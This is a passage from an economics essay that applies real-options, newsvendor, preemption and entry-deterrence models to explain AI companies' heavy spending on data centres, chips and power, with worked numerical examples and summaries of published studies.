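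Real options logic probably explains part of this shortage. A power company considering a new station faces an irreversible cost, uncertain forecasts of data centre demand, and the prospect that the new station will lower the price its existing ones receive. Crosier and colleagues find that it can be best for such a company to stop building even while demand keeps growing. But when power companies wait, power gets scarcer, and a data centre company has more reason to secure supply early.

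The option argument is fairly good for sites and power, and weaker for chips. The oil industry offers a precedent. When oil prices fell and became harder to predict in the mid-1980s, companies paid more than ever for offshore leases but spent less on developing them. Pindyck thinks option value helps explain this, since a lease is a right to drill later, and drilling uses up that right.

If AI companies were mostly buying options, they should be spending heavily on land and grid connections and holding back on chips. Instead, servers and other short-lived equipment take up most of what Alphabet and Microsoft spend on infrastructure. Many of the chips immediately serve paying customers, so they may still be a good investment, but buying them needs some other justification, such as current demand or a real growth option.

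### How long construction times change the answer

Pindyck's widget factory takes no time to build, so a firm can wait for good news and then start profiting at once. But if a plant takes five years to build, a firm that waits for a boom before starting will miss the boom's first five years. Waiting also protects that firm less, because today's news is a poor guide to market conditions when the plant opens. For these reasons, uncertainty can speed up investment when construction takes a long time, as Bar-Ilan and Strange showed in 1996.

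*Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) examines how large this effect is for a firm resembling an electric utility. The firm has to meet growing but unpredictable demand. It pays one cost for each unit of demand it can't serve and another for each unit of idle capacity. Each expansion also has a fixed cost, so the firm adds capacity in large steps. When construction takes one year, uncertainty delays investment, as usual, although each plant is larger when the firm does build. When construction takes eight years, uncertainty has much less effect, and for plausible numbers the firm builds slightly earlier and chooses somewhat smaller plants.

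If the discount rate is zero and construction takes longer than a threshold, the firm should follow the same plan as if it knew how demand would grow.

Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, reached a similar conclusion with a modified version of Bar-Ilan and Strange's model. With short lags, uncertainty reduces investment, as usual. With long lags, moderate uncertainty raises investment, but high uncertainty lowers it again.

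A data centre that opens a year or two after the order is much closer to the one-year case than to the eight-year case, while a new gas turbine is closer to the eight-year case. The gain from uncertainty is small even in the eight-year case, so long lead times mostly remove a reason to wait and add little reason to build on an enormous scale.

Expected growth during construction is a stronger reason to start early. *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty* (Delaney, 2022) gives a formula for the project value at which a firm should invest. In one numerical example, a project costs 100 and its value grows by 10% a year on average. Without a delay, the firm should invest once the value reaches about 235. With a two-year delay, it should invest at about 192, because it expects the project to be worth 235 by the time it opens.

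This works only for a firm that trusts its growth forecast. Delaney also considers investors who don't know the odds and plan for the worst growth rate they consider plausible. If that rate is -10% a year, a two-year delay raises the trigger from about 116 to 141. The odds for AI demand in 2028 are not well established, so a cautious board could reasonably decide that the same construction time requires a wider safety margin.

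Bar-Ilan and colleagues proved that the next decision of the firm in their model depends only on its "committed capacity", the total of what it has built and what it has under construction. Similarly, anyone judging whether a hyperscaler should order more needs to count what it has already ordered. Alphabet's purchase commitments are so large that the chips it now runs are only part of its committed capacity.

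### Paying for the site first

A company can build in stages, securing a site and power now and deciding about the chips later. Majd and Pindyck (1987), in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, point out that firms can usually adjust their spending during construction as new information arrives, and that an ordinary NPV calculation ignores this flexibility.

In an example without discounting, a finished data centre costs 100, of which 10 is for the site and power and 90 is for chips. It pays 200 if AI demand is strong, which has a probability of 30%, and 40 otherwise. The company will learn whether demand is strong after it has secured the site but before it has to order the chips.

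| Plan | Working | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build everything now | 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 40 − 100 | −12 |
| Buy the site now, and chips only after good news | 0.3 × (200 − 90) − 10 | +23 |
| Wait, if entering late costs nothing | 0.3 × (200 − 100) | +30 |
| Wait, if lateness cuts the good payoff to 150 | 0.3 × (150 − 100) | +15 |

Staging is worth 35 more than building everything, entirely because the company avoids spending 90 on chips that earn only 40 in the bad case. If entering late doesn't reduce the payoff, waiting is better still, because the company can also put off buying the site. Buying the site now is in effect paying 10 to avoid being late, which beats waiting if being late would cut the payoff in the good case below about 177.

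The example favours staging by assuming a very cheap site. With Alphabet's split of 35% for data centres and 65% for equipment, staging would be worth only 5.5, which is less than the value of waiting even at the lower payoff of 150. If the company could recover half the cost of an unused building, staging would be worth about 18, again more than waiting. Buying land and a grid connection but postponing the building would also help. Meta's leases in Louisiana and Texas could be options of this kind, depending on how much Meta would have to pay to leave them.

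The company may also have to run some chips to learn anything. Suppose it must spend 20 on a first batch to find out whether demand is strong, and gets back 8 if demand is weak. The plan is then worth $0.3 \times (200-70) + 0.7 \times 8 - 30 = 14.6$. Learning by building costs something, as it does for GATE's planner, but starting with a small batch still lets the company stop before it buys the rest.

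Buying all the chips at once makes sense if strong demand is fairly likely and delay is costly. With even odds of strong demand, building everything at once is worth 20 and building in stages is worth 45. But if chips ordered after demand proves strong would arrive late, and the delay would reduce the 200 payoff by more than 50, the company should build everything now. At the original 30% odds, building everything at once is never the best plan, however costly the delay, because a company that builds in stages can stop after losing 10.

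### How much to build before demand is known

Sometimes a company can't wait to see how much demand there will be. If capacity for 2028 has to be ordered in 2026, the company must guess how much it will need. This is called the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers in the morning without knowing how many will sell and can't get more later.

Let $C_u$ be the loss from being one unit short and $C_o$ the loss from having one unit idle. If $F(K)$ is the probability that demand is no more than capacity $K$, then one more unit will stand idle with probability $F(K)$ and find a use with probability $1-F(K)$. The seller should keep adding units until the expected loss from idleness equals the expected loss from shortage:

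$$C_o\,F(K) = C_u\,(1-F(K)), \quad \text{so} \quad F(K^*) = \frac{C_u}{C_u + C_o}$$

If a unit of shortage costs three times as much as a unit of idle capacity, $F(K^*)$ is 75%, and the company should build enough to meet demand in 75% of outcomes. Suppose demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The company should build 75, although it expects to need only 50. If the range is only 40 to 60, it should build 55. More uncertainty leads to more building in this example, the reverse of McDonald and Siegel's result, because the newsvendor has no option to wait.

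The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. Pindyck's *Irreversible Investment, Capacity Choice, and the Value of the Firm* studies firms that can add capacity later but can't get rid of it. Under even moderate uncertainty, such a firm should choose a much smaller capacity than it would if it could reverse its investment. A hyperscaler is somewhere in between. It can't get a new data centre by next month, but it can add one the year after next, and an idle server, unlike an unsold newspaper, may still be useful next year.

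An AI server that costs 100 has to bring in about 23 a year to break even, so leaving it idle costs about 23 a year. If it brings in 25 when it has customers, being one server short costs only 2. The newsvendor ratio is then $2/(2+23)$, or 8%, which means the company should run short in 92% of outcomes. On these numbers, ordinary rental profits are far too small to justify spare capacity.

The ratio would reach three to one only if being a server short cost about 69 a year. Some sellers have claimed profits of roughly that size. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in May 2024 that a cloud provider could earn $5 in rent for every $1 it spent on an Nvidia server. Spread over six years, and after running costs of 5 a year, that rent comes to 78 a year on a server costing 100, and the rule gives about 70%. But Nvidia was selling the servers, and a margin like that would attract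 a lot of new capacity.

Otherwise the loss from a shortage has to include more than missed rent. Customers may leave for good, or a lab may fall behind because it couldn't train its next model. These losses could easily be several times the missed rent, but they depend on what rivals do and on how valuable AI becomes. An argument for spare capacity based on them is therefore no stronger than the rivalry or expectations explanation it relies on.

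Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, made a well-known version of the newsvendor argument on an earnings call in July 2024, when he said that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting" for the company. He accepted that Alphabet might be spending too much but said the infrastructure would be "widely useful for us" anyway, NBC DFW reported.

In newsvendor terms, Pichai was claiming that $C_u$ is large and $C_o$ is small. A small $C_o$ is plausible for Alphabet, which can move spare servers to search, YouTube or its own research. If that work is worth 15 a year, a spare server costs 8 instead of 23, and a shortage has to cost only 24 for the ratio of $C_u$ to $C_o$ to reach three to one. A company that rents out servers and has no large business of its own to use the spare ones can't make the same argument.

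Taken literally, the remark implies that Alphabet should have spare capacity most of the time. At a ratio of three to one, it would fall short in a quarter of outcomes, and at ten to one, in about a tenth. Yet by autumn 2026 Google Cloud's revenue had doubled in a year, and Microsoft, which faces much the same market, still couldn't meet demand. Demand may have been near the top of what these companies had thought likely, or they may have lacked the chips and power to build as much as they wanted. So far, the 2024 fears that they were overbuilding look wrong.

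Alphabet's plan to raise its spending again in 2027 is consistent with Pichai still holding this view. But overinvesting has become more dangerous now that Alphabet's capex exceeds the cash from its operations. Search and YouTube can also use only a limited number of spare servers, so each additional idle server is worth less as Alphabet buys more.

The remark also can't justify one increase after another. If the ratio of $C_u$ to $C_o$ is high, a company should build up to a certain point in its range of forecasts and then stop. To keep raising its plans, Alphabet must also have raised its forecast of demand or decided that being short is even more costly than it thought. David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, suspected the reason was the cost of being short. Within a day of Pichai's remark, he cited it as support for the view that game theory and the fear of missing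 out were driving AI capex more than revenue or usage.

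## The case that firms build early because rivals might move first

A firm that waits to learn more about demand risks a rival building first. McDonald and Siegel's main model leaves out this risk because only one firm has the opportunity to invest, and it can wait as long as it likes. None of the hyperscalers is in that position, so an analysis of their spending also has to account for preemption.

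Preemption is a good reply to the argument that uncertainty should make these companies slow to build, but a much weaker reply to the argument that they are building at a loss. It answers the second argument only if the companies have profits to lose by not building.

### How preemption works

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, studied how firms choose when to adopt a new technology. Suppose there are two firms, adopting gets cheaper every year, and the first to adopt earns extra profit until the other catches up. A firm that was sure of going first would choose, say, 2030. But a rival that expects this would do better to adopt in late 2029 and collect the extra profit itself. The first firm anticipates this and plans for the middle of 2029, so the rival plans for that spring.

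The earlier a firm adopts, the less attractive going first becomes, because the technology is still expensive. Firms stop trying to preempt each other at the date when going first is worth exactly as much as going second. One firm then adopts, and the other is content to wait for a later date that suits it. Fudenberg and Tirole call this rent equalization. Competition to be first eliminates the whole advantage of being first.

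The argument holds only if both firms are free to change their plans. In an earlier model by Jennifer Reinganum, firms commit to their dates in advance, so the leader can safely wait for the date it likes best. The argument also assumes there are only two firms. Fudenberg and Tirole show that rents don't have to be equal with more than two firms, so one of four hyperscalers might keep some of the gain from moving early.

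Nothing in this story is uncertain, so there is no option value for the race to destroy. Smets added random demand in 1991, as Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, recounts. Grenadier, Weeds, and Huisman and Kort then developed the combination of preemption and real options into a field of its own, sometimes called option games. (Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, and Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, extend this line of work to races in which a disaster would hit every competitor.)

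### A two-firm example

Two identical firms can each build one data centre at a cost of 1. Demand, $X$, moves randomly. A data centre earns $X$ a year while it is the only one and $X/2$ a year once there are two. The discount rate exceeds the expected growth of demand by 0.04, so income that starts at $X$ a year is worth $X/0.04 = 25X$ today. The constant $b$ from McDonald and Siegel's formula is 2, so a firm with no rivals should wait until the data centre is worth twice its cost.

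It is easiest to begin with whichever firm builds second, the follower. By then the leader has already built, so the follower has nobody left to fear and can use the ordinary rule. Its data centre would be worth $12.5X$, and it builds when that reaches 2, at a demand of 0.16. It gains $2 - 1 = 1$ at that moment. With $b = 2$, the right to receive 1 when demand first reaches 0.16 is worth $(X/0.16)^2$ today, so the follower's value is

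$$F(X) = \left(\frac{X}{0.16}\right)^2$$

The leader has the market to itself until demand reaches 0.16. It then loses half its income, and that loss is worth $12.5 \times 0.16 = 2$ when it happens. If the leader builds at demand $X$, its value after paying for the data centre is

$$L(X) = 25X - 1 - 2\left(\frac{X}{0.16}\right)^2$$

| Demand when the leader builds | Leader's value | Follower's value |
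| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.050 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.053 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.060 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 0.080 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.160 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A monopolist protected from all rivals would build when $25X = 2$, at a demand of 0.08. Neither firm can wait that long here, because at 0.08 the leader's position is worth twice the follower's. Each firm would rather build at 0.079 than let the other build first at 0.08. The same reasoning applies at 0.079 and at each lower level of demand down to about 0.053, where the two positions are worth the same. Below that, a firm would rather let its rival go first.

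So the threat from the rival means the first data centre is built when demand reaches 0.053 instead of 0.08. A firm with an exclusive right to go first would wait for 0.08, and at a demand of 0.053 that right would be worth 0.22. The leader in the race gets half that, 0.11.

Demand has to grow by half to get from 0.053 to 0.08, which would take about eleven months at the pace of the three big clouds' sales growth over the past year. This is only a rough guide to the size of the effect, because the example assumes much slower growth on average. Eleven months is a long time when a server has a six-year accounting life. But it changes when a company builds, and by itself gives no reason to build more in total.

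### Why preemption stops at break-even

A leader that builds at 0.053 gives up most of the reward for waiting, but its value is still positive. It wouldn't build at an expected loss, because it would rather be the follower, whose value can't fall below zero.

A stronger advantage for the leader doesn't change this. Let $s$ be what each firm earns per unit of demand once both have built; above, $s$ was 0.5. With the other numbers unchanged, the follower builds at $0.08/s$ and the leader at $0.08/(2-s)$.

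| Each firm's profit per unit of demand when both have built | Leader builds at | Follower builds at | Value of each firm when the leader builds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.073 | 0.089 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.044 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.040 | never | 0 |

In the last row, the winner takes everything and the leader follows the ordinary NPV rule, building at 0.04, where a data centre that will never face a competitor is worth exactly what it costs. Weeds finds the same limit in a model of a patent race, where the first firm to start does so at the simple break-even point when it is almost certain to win. Riordan and Salant (1994), in *Preemptive Adoptions of an Emerging Technology*, study two firms that compete fiercely on price and can adopt a series of improvements. They find that one firm makes every adoption and earns zero discounted profits, though this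 need not hold when competition is less intense.

Even a winner-take-all race, then, can only remove the option premium, which is the extra value above cost that a firm would wait for if it had no rivals. For AI compute this premium might be large. At a volatility of 40% and a payout rate of 4%, for example, extreme preemption would lower the project value that triggers investment from 3.7 times the project's cost to the cost itself. Preemption is therefore a reasonable explanation for why hyperscalers aren't waiting for more certainty, but it doesn't answer the objection that the data centres are worth less than they cost on the companies' own forecasts.

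Real rivals probably wait until somewhat after the break-even point to build, because each knows its own costs much better than the other's. Weeds cites a model by Lambrecht and Perraudin in which firms with private information about their costs build after that point but before a monopolist would.

The example fits the hyperscalers badly in two ways. First, one firm in the example builds while the other waits for demand to triple, whereas all four companies are building at once. Demand may already have passed the point at which even a follower would build. If so, each company would be building now anyway, and preemption explains little of the current spending, though it may explain why the spending started. Second, the example assumes that each firm sees the other's move immediately. If both built at 0.053 by accident, each would own half a market and lose a third of its money. A company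 that orders a site and chips a year or two before they come into use may learn too late that three others have done the same. A preemption race could plausibly end in losses this way, but they would result from an accident that each company would have wanted to avoid.

### Profits to defend

Both firms in the example started with no existing business. The hyperscalers have very profitable businesses to lose, like the earlier pair of firms that each built to protect a business worth 60. Those two firms were also competing for a new market, but protecting an existing business can justify building even when there is no new market to win.

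Suppose two firms earn 10 each, and building AI capacity costs 5. If only one builds, it attracts customers from the other and takes in 16, which leaves it with 11 after paying for the capacity. The other is left with 3. If both build, neither gains customers, so each takes in 10 and keeps 5. The table shows what one firm ends up with in each case.

| | Rival builds | Rival doesn't build |
| --- | --- | --- |
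| Firm builds | 5 | 11 |
| Firm doesn't build | 3 | 10 |

Each firm is again better off building whatever its rival does, so both build. Each spends 5 without gaining on the other, and finishes with 5 instead of 10.

The project leaves profits 5 lower than today but 2 higher than if the firm were left behind, and only the second comparison matters to the decision. Investing is therefore rational even though it loses money relative to the status quo, a result that preemption alone couldn't produce.

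The result depends on the cost of building. If it is 6.5 instead of 5, neither firm gains by building first, since a lone builder would end up with 9.5 instead of 10. But a firm whose rival has built should still follow, because 3.5 is better than 3. There are then two stable outcomes, one where both firms build and one where neither does, and which one happens depends on what each firm expects the other to do. A confident prediction that everyone is about to build could be enough to make it come true. Above a cost of 7, even following isn't worthwhile.

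The decision depends just as much on what happens to the firm that stays out. If it could keep 8 instead of 3, perhaps by renting capacity and catching up later, it should let its rival build alone. The argument for defensive spending therefore depends on the claim that falling behind in compute is very costly and hard to repair, as did Zuckerberg's case for building early. Outsiders can't observe how much a firm would lose by staying out, so a manager can justify almost any project by exaggerating that loss.

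The financial columnist Edward Chancellor applied this reasoning to AI in a 2025 article in the Malaysian newspaper The Sun. He expects the investment to earn a poor return but thinks the companies are trapped, because a cloud provider that doesn't invest risks losing business to those that do. Charles Carter of Marathon Asset Management adds in the article that AI may eventually erode the competitive advantages protecting the companies' older, extremely profitable businesses. Chancellor compares the companies' position to that of European phone companies that massively overpaid for 3G mobile spectrum at auctions in Britain and elsewhere.

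By a rough estimate, defending its existing business could explain a few years of Alphabet's capital spending. Its operations brought in about $42 billion of cash in the third quarter of 2026, or about $170 billion a year. If failing to build would permanently cost it a fifth of that, the loss would be worth about $340 billion at a 10% cost of capital. Avoiding that loss would justify about 20 months of capex at the 2026 rate, even if the new capacity earned nothing beyond keeping old customers. But Alphabet can't sensibly spend $200 billion every year, indefinitely, to protect a business that brings in $170 billion. It also needs new revenue to justify spending that stays at this level or keeps rising.

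Frontier labs had little to defend when they began buying compute on a large scale, so this argument applied much less to them than to Alphabet or Microsoft. It applies more now that labs such as Anthropic have large revenues to protect.

Existing profits can also slow a company down. If nobody else is about to build, a new product that takes customers from a firm's old one is worth less to that firm than to a newcomer. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2011) studies this with data on hard disk drive makers from 1981 to 1998. It starts from the observation that established firms innovate more slowly than entrants, although the wish to preempt rivals should speed them up. In that industry, at least, this wish evidently didn't outweigh everything else. The defensive argument for AI spending requires established companies to believe that their old products will lose customers whether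 or not they build, a belief that most likely comes from their expectations about AI.

### Building into a falling market

Property developers are known for starting new offices and flats just as demand starts to fall. Grenadier (1996), in *The Strategic Exercise of Options*, offers an explanation in which each developer acts rationally.

Suppose two landlords own ageing buildings on neighbouring plots, and either can redevelop. While demand is high, a landlord who redevelops can expect the neighbour to do the same at once. Going first then brings no advantage, and both may prefer to keep collecting rent on the old buildings and hope for a still better market. If demand starts to fall, it approaches the level (0.16 in the two-firm example) below which a second redevelopment would no longer be worthwhile. A landlord who builds just before demand drops below that level will have the only new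 building for quite some time, while the other is left with an old one that is losing tenants. Both landlords can see this, so both build, adding new space to a shrinking market.

Bulan, Mayer and Somerville (2006), in *Irreversible Investment, Real Options, and Competition*, call this a "panic" equilibrium and found some evidence of it in 1,214 Vancouver condominium projects built between 1979 and 1998. At any given level of prices, developers were more likely to start building when they expected prices to rise quickly, but also when they expected prices to fall quickly. The data don't show the developers' reasons, so the second pattern is consistent with Grenadier's account but doesn't prove it. Developers might also have rushed to finish before their lenders lost patience.

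If Grenadier is right, a company that keeps ordering chips while rental prices for compute are falling is not necessarily acting irrationally. The parallel with real estate is loose, though. A landlord chooses once between an old building and a new one that will stand for decades. A hyperscaler adds capacity every quarter and has to replace its servers within a few years, so its advantage from being the last to build before a downturn is much shorter.

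### When rivals wait for each other

Rivalry can also make firms build later. Fudenberg and Tirole found that if there is little to gain by going first, two firms can adopt together at a late date that suits both. Weeds shows that this can happen even in a research race, where one might expect the fear of losing to be strongest.

In Weeds's model, two firms can each pay a fixed cost to start looking for the same invention. A firm that has started has a constant chance of success each year, and the first to succeed gets a patent while the other gets nothing. The patent's value moves at random, so both firms would like to wait for it to rise. But once one firm starts, it could succeed any day, so the other starts sooner than it otherwise would. This shortens the leader's time searching alone, so a firm deciding when to start has to consider how its choice will affect its rival's timing. Weeds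 compares the firms to long-distance runners, who stay in a pack at a moderate pace until one tries to break away near the end.

Whether firms race or wait depends largely on uncertainty. With an interest rate of 4%, no expected growth in the patent's value, and a success rate of 10% a year, Weeds's formulas give a break-even patent value of 1.4 times the cost of the research.

- **With a volatility of 20%**, a lone firm would wait until the patent was worth 2.8 times the cost. Two rivals race: one starts at about 1.6 times and the other at about 3.5.
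- **With a volatility of 60%**, a lone firm would wait until 8.9 times the cost. Two rivals can both hold back until 15.2 times, much later than if neither had a competitor.

At the higher volatility, the rivals can hold back, but they can also still race. If each firm believes that the other is about to start, each does best to start early, and the belief proves correct. Weeds describes starting early as attacking in order to defend, and considers it somewhat irrational because both firms would be better off in any of the outcomes where they wait. But neither firm is making a mistake given what it expects the other to do, so racing is a stable outcome, as waiting is.

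AI is highly uncertain, and in this model uncertainty favours waiting. But the hyperscalers clearly aren't waiting, so if they were ever holding back together, at least one has since moved. Weeds predicts that a sudden burst of activity then follows, as rivals who have held back start both projects at once. This is excessive by the standard of two firms planning together, which would start one project early and add the other later.

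Weeds's result suggests that competition alone isn't enough to explain early building. The first mover must also gain an advantage that lasts long enough to matter. If a rival can copy a frontier lab's new model within a few months, the lab gains little by being first, and moving early is more likely to prompt everyone else to build.

### How strong preemption is in real industries

Preemption is hard to measure because a firm that builds early to forestall a rival looks just like one that builds early to meet strong demand. If preemption works, the rival also never appears. Economists have separated the two motives in a few industries, and their estimates of preemption's effect are mostly modest.

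Schmidt-Dengler (2006), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, studied when American hospitals bought MRI scanners and found that competition substantially changed both the timing and the hospitals' payoffs. Most of this effect came from business stealing, meaning that a scanner earns less if a nearby hospital also has one. A significant but small share came from preemption, where a hospital changes its purchase date because a rival might otherwise buy before it does.

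Gil, Houde and colleagues (2024), in *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion*, studied drive-in cinemas, which spread across the United States after the Second World War. Entering early to keep rivals out only makes sense in mid-sized markets, because the owner in a very small county has no second cinema to worry about, and in a very large county rivals will come whatever the first owner does. The researchers measured market size by the share of warm days in the year, since drive-ins often had to close in bad weather. Across 2,713 counties, cinemas were most likely to open before 1950 in those with a middling number of warm days, which is the pattern preemption would produce.

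Gil and colleagues then estimated how owners would have behaved if they could have committed to their opening dates in advance. Preemption raised the number of early entrants in mid-sized markets by as much as 50%, but it did not change the eventual number of cinemas. The version published in the RAND Journal of Economics in 2026, *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion*, lowered the upper estimate to 40%. Because owners opened before the technology got cheaper, they paid about 5% more to enter, and the expected value of their firms was about 1% lower. If preemption in AI worked like this, it would move a lot of construction forward by a year or two and cost shareholders little.

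In the Vancouver data, developers waited when demand was uncertain, but less so when they had more potential rivals nearby. When the volatility of flat prices rose by one standard deviation, a developer became on average 13% less likely to start building in a given month, about the same effect as a 9% fall in prices. Bulan and colleagues then counted the other unbuilt projects within a kilometre or two of each site. With 23 potential rivals within a kilometre, the average number, the effect of volatility was again 13%. With 50% more rivals, it was 9%. For the 5% of projects with the most rivals, volatility made practically no difference.

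The number of rivals had no detectable effect of its own on the pace of building. It only weakened the effect of uncertainty. This is roughly what the two-firm example predicts, since there too a rival can take away the reason to wait but can't push a firm into building below break-even. (The count of rivals has a weakness, which is that it includes only projects that somebody eventually built.)

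Other economists doubt that competition always has this effect. Bulan and colleagues cite Novy-Marx, who argues that waiting keeps its value under competition when products differ, as buildings in different places do, and when owners give up different amounts by building. To customers, data centres differ less than flats do, because most users don't care where a model runs. Sites with a large power connection differ a great deal, but they are also scarce, and a company that waits may lose the best ones to a rival.

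Hospitals, cinemas and flats are local businesses with limited profits at stake. If the first company to build much more capable AI takes most of a huge market, preemption could be far stronger than in any of these cases, and no historical estimate would show it. But the cinema study suggests that a firm gains less from building early in a larger market, because there will be room for rivals anyway. Companies that expect AI to bring in trillions of dollars should therefore also expect several competitors to survive, as Amodei does, unless the technology gives the leader a lasting advantage.

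A company can more plausibly preempt its rivals by securing inputs. New power supply is slow to arrive, so a rival that signs for it now may leave none for companies that wait, however many customers there are. Like the option argument, the preemption argument is therefore more convincing for sites and electricity than for chips, except when chips are so scarce that a company that delays its order must wait behind its rivals.

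## The case that excess capacity keeps rivals out

Entry deterrence might give a company a reason to build more capacity than it needs, whereas preemption only gives it a reason to build early. A cloud provider with plenty of capacity can cut its prices as soon as a competitor enters the market. A competitor that expects this may decide not to build, leaving the provider with a market it would otherwise have had to share. If this works, capacity that fails a payback test can still be worth having because it protects the profits from the company's other assets.

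### A threat has to be worth carrying out

Spence (1977), in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, argued that existing firms keep newcomers out when they own enough capacity to make entry unprofitable. They can leave some of it idle, because potential rivals know it could be used if they entered. Capacity deters entry partly because it is irreversible. A company that could quickly sell its plant would not deter rivals. Irreversibility, which makes waiting valuable in Pindyck's models, is therefore an advantage here.

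In *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1979, journal version 1980), Dixit examined what a firm already in a market, the incumbent, would do after a newcomer entered. Producing at full capacity lowers the price for the incumbent too. If the incumbent would earn more by producing less, the newcomer can ignore its threat to produce at full capacity.

*Entry Deterrence and Predation*, a set of lecture notes from the Athens University of Economics and Business, describes Dixit's three-stage game. The incumbent chooses its capacity, the entrant decides whether to enter, and then each firm in the market chooses how much to produce. The incumbent can add capacity after entry but can't reduce it.

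Suppose the price is 120 minus total output. Each unit costs 20 to produce and requires one unit of capacity, which costs 40. The entrant also pays a one-off cost of 100 to enter.

1. If the incumbent produces $q_1$, the entrant's best output is $(60-q_1)/2$, and it earns the square of that before the entry cost. It recovers the 100 only if it produces more than 10 units, so it stays out if it expects the incumbent to produce 40.
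2. An incumbent that has already paid for 40 units of capacity compares the price only with the running cost of 20. If an entrant produced 10 units, the incumbent would like to produce $(120-20-10)/2 = 45$. It would therefore use all 40, and the threat is credible.
3. The incumbent then has to decide whether keeping the entrant out is worth the expense.

| Situation | Incumbent's capacity | Price | Incumbent's profit | Entrant's profit |
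| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No entrant to worry about | 30 | 90 | 900 | |
| Incumbent lets the entrant in | 30 | 75 | 450 | 125 |
| Incumbent keeps the entrant out | 40 | 80 | 800 | 0 |

The incumbent builds 40 units of capacity, a third more than it would if no rival could enter. This reduces its profit by 100 but prevents a loss of 450. It uses all of the extra capacity, because once it has paid for 40 units it would like to sell 50. An outsider who looked only for idle factories would therefore find no sign of deterrence.

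Capacity above about 47 units adds nothing to the threat, because the incumbent would not want to produce more than that after entry. If entry cost only 16, the entrant would stay out only if it expected the incumbent to produce 52 units. Spence's incumbent might build capacity for 52, sell 50 and keep two in reserve. But if the entrant came in, the incumbent would cut back to 47, and the entrant would make a profit of 28.

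So in this example, overbuilding is useful only if the cost of entry is between about 44 and 225. Below 44, no credible amount of capacity keeps the entrant out. Above 225, the entrant stays away even if the incumbent builds just 30.

Later economists found conditions under which idle capacity can deter entry. In *Holding idle capacity to deter entry*, Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1985) questioned the assumption that an incumbent wants to produce less when its rival produces more. With some demand curves it wants to produce more, so an entrant has reason to fear that the incumbent would put its idle capacity to use. The same three economists show in *Multimarket Oligopoly* that this can happen when a 1% change in price always changes sales by the same percentage. In *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry*, Allen, Deneckere and colleagues (2000) find that an incumbent may also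 hold idle capacity when firms compete on price and need time to build.

*Demand Growth and Strategically Useful Idle Capacity* (Robles, 2000) presents the version of the argument most relevant to compute, in which demand grows between two periods and an incumbent may deter entry with capacity that is partly idle in the first. By this reasoning, a half-empty data centre in 2026 could discourage a rival from building for the customers of 2028. But a company that expected growth and knew that construction takes two years might own the same half-empty building without intending to deter anyone.

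### Deterrence when demand is uncertain

In *Uncertainty and entry deterrence*, Maskin (1999) showed that uncertain demand makes deterrence more expensive. Suppose the 120 in the example becomes either 150 or 90, with equal odds, and both firms must build before they know which. An incumbent with 40 units would run all of them in a good year but not in a bad one. The price therefore falls less in bad years than it rises in good ones, and an entrant would now expect a profit of about 69.

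To keep the entrant out, the incumbent needs about 50 units instead of 40, and its expected profit falls from 800 to about 600. The incumbent would earn about 440 if it let the entrant in. Deterrence is still the better choice, but its advantage has fallen by more than half.

Huisman and Kort (2015), in *Strategic capacity investment under uncertainty*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, firms choose both when to invest and how much. The first firm builds more than it otherwise would because a larger plant delays the second firm's investment and makes it smaller. Greater uncertainty makes this strategy more attractive because it gives the second firm more reason to wait, which prolongs the first firm's monopoly.

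The models disagree partly because they make different assumptions about what the incumbent can do in a bad year. In Maskin's model, the incumbent can cut its output. In models like Huisman and Kort's, firms always produce at full capacity, so the entrant can't expect the incumbent to cut back. Compute fits the second assumption quite well, because most of its cost is sunk. In the payback sum, a server that costs 100 has running costs of about 5 a year but has to bring in about 28 a year to cover all its costs. Its owner should keep renting it out at any price above 5 a year. A very large cloud provider might still withdraw some servers to support prices, or use them for its own research.

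Even then, deterrence doesn't always lead to a bigger company. According to *Strategic Capacity Investment Under Uncertainty* (2013), an earlier version of Huisman and Kort's paper, the first investor always ends up larger than its rival in very uncertain markets. With moderate uncertainty, the race to be first can make it invest so early that it can't afford a large plant.

Both firms in that model are new to the market, whereas the hyperscalers already have a lot of capacity. *Entry deterrence by timing rather than overinvestment* (Huberts, Dawid and colleagues, 2019) models an incumbent that can expand once and an entrant that can build once. The incumbent expands sooner than a monopolist facing no threat of entry would, but by less. It expands by less because demand is still low at that point, and a big expansion would reduce the price it gets for its existing output.

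An earlier version, *Entry Deterrence by Timing rather than Overinvestment* (Huberts, Dawid and colleagues, 2015), gives a numerical example. The entrant would be willing to invest first once a demand index reached 167, so the incumbent expands at that point. The entrant then waits to invest until the index reaches 208. In another case, an incumbent that starts with 2 units of capacity adds 0.48 units when the index reaches 157. Without a rival, it would have waited until 254 and added 1.42 units.

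If expansions come in only one size, the entrant moves first instead, because it has no existing sales to hurt. Data centres come in many sizes, so the flexible version probably fits them better. That version supports building sooner in modest steps more than it supports the enormous sums the hyperscalers are spending.

### What companies in other industries did

Lieberman (1987), in *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry*, tested the theory on 38 chemical products, using case studies and statistical models of when firms invested. If incumbents were building to keep rivals out, they should have invested differently from new entrants. In general they didn't, and Lieberman concluded that incumbents rarely built excess capacity in advance to deter entry.

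In a study of 39 chemical products, *Postentry Investment and Market Structure in the Chemical Processing Industries* (1987), Lieberman found that incumbents in highly concentrated industries did fight newcomers after they entered, by investing faster. But when another incumbent expanded, they cut back their investment to make room for it. By contrast, each hyperscaler has raised its spending while the others raised theirs.

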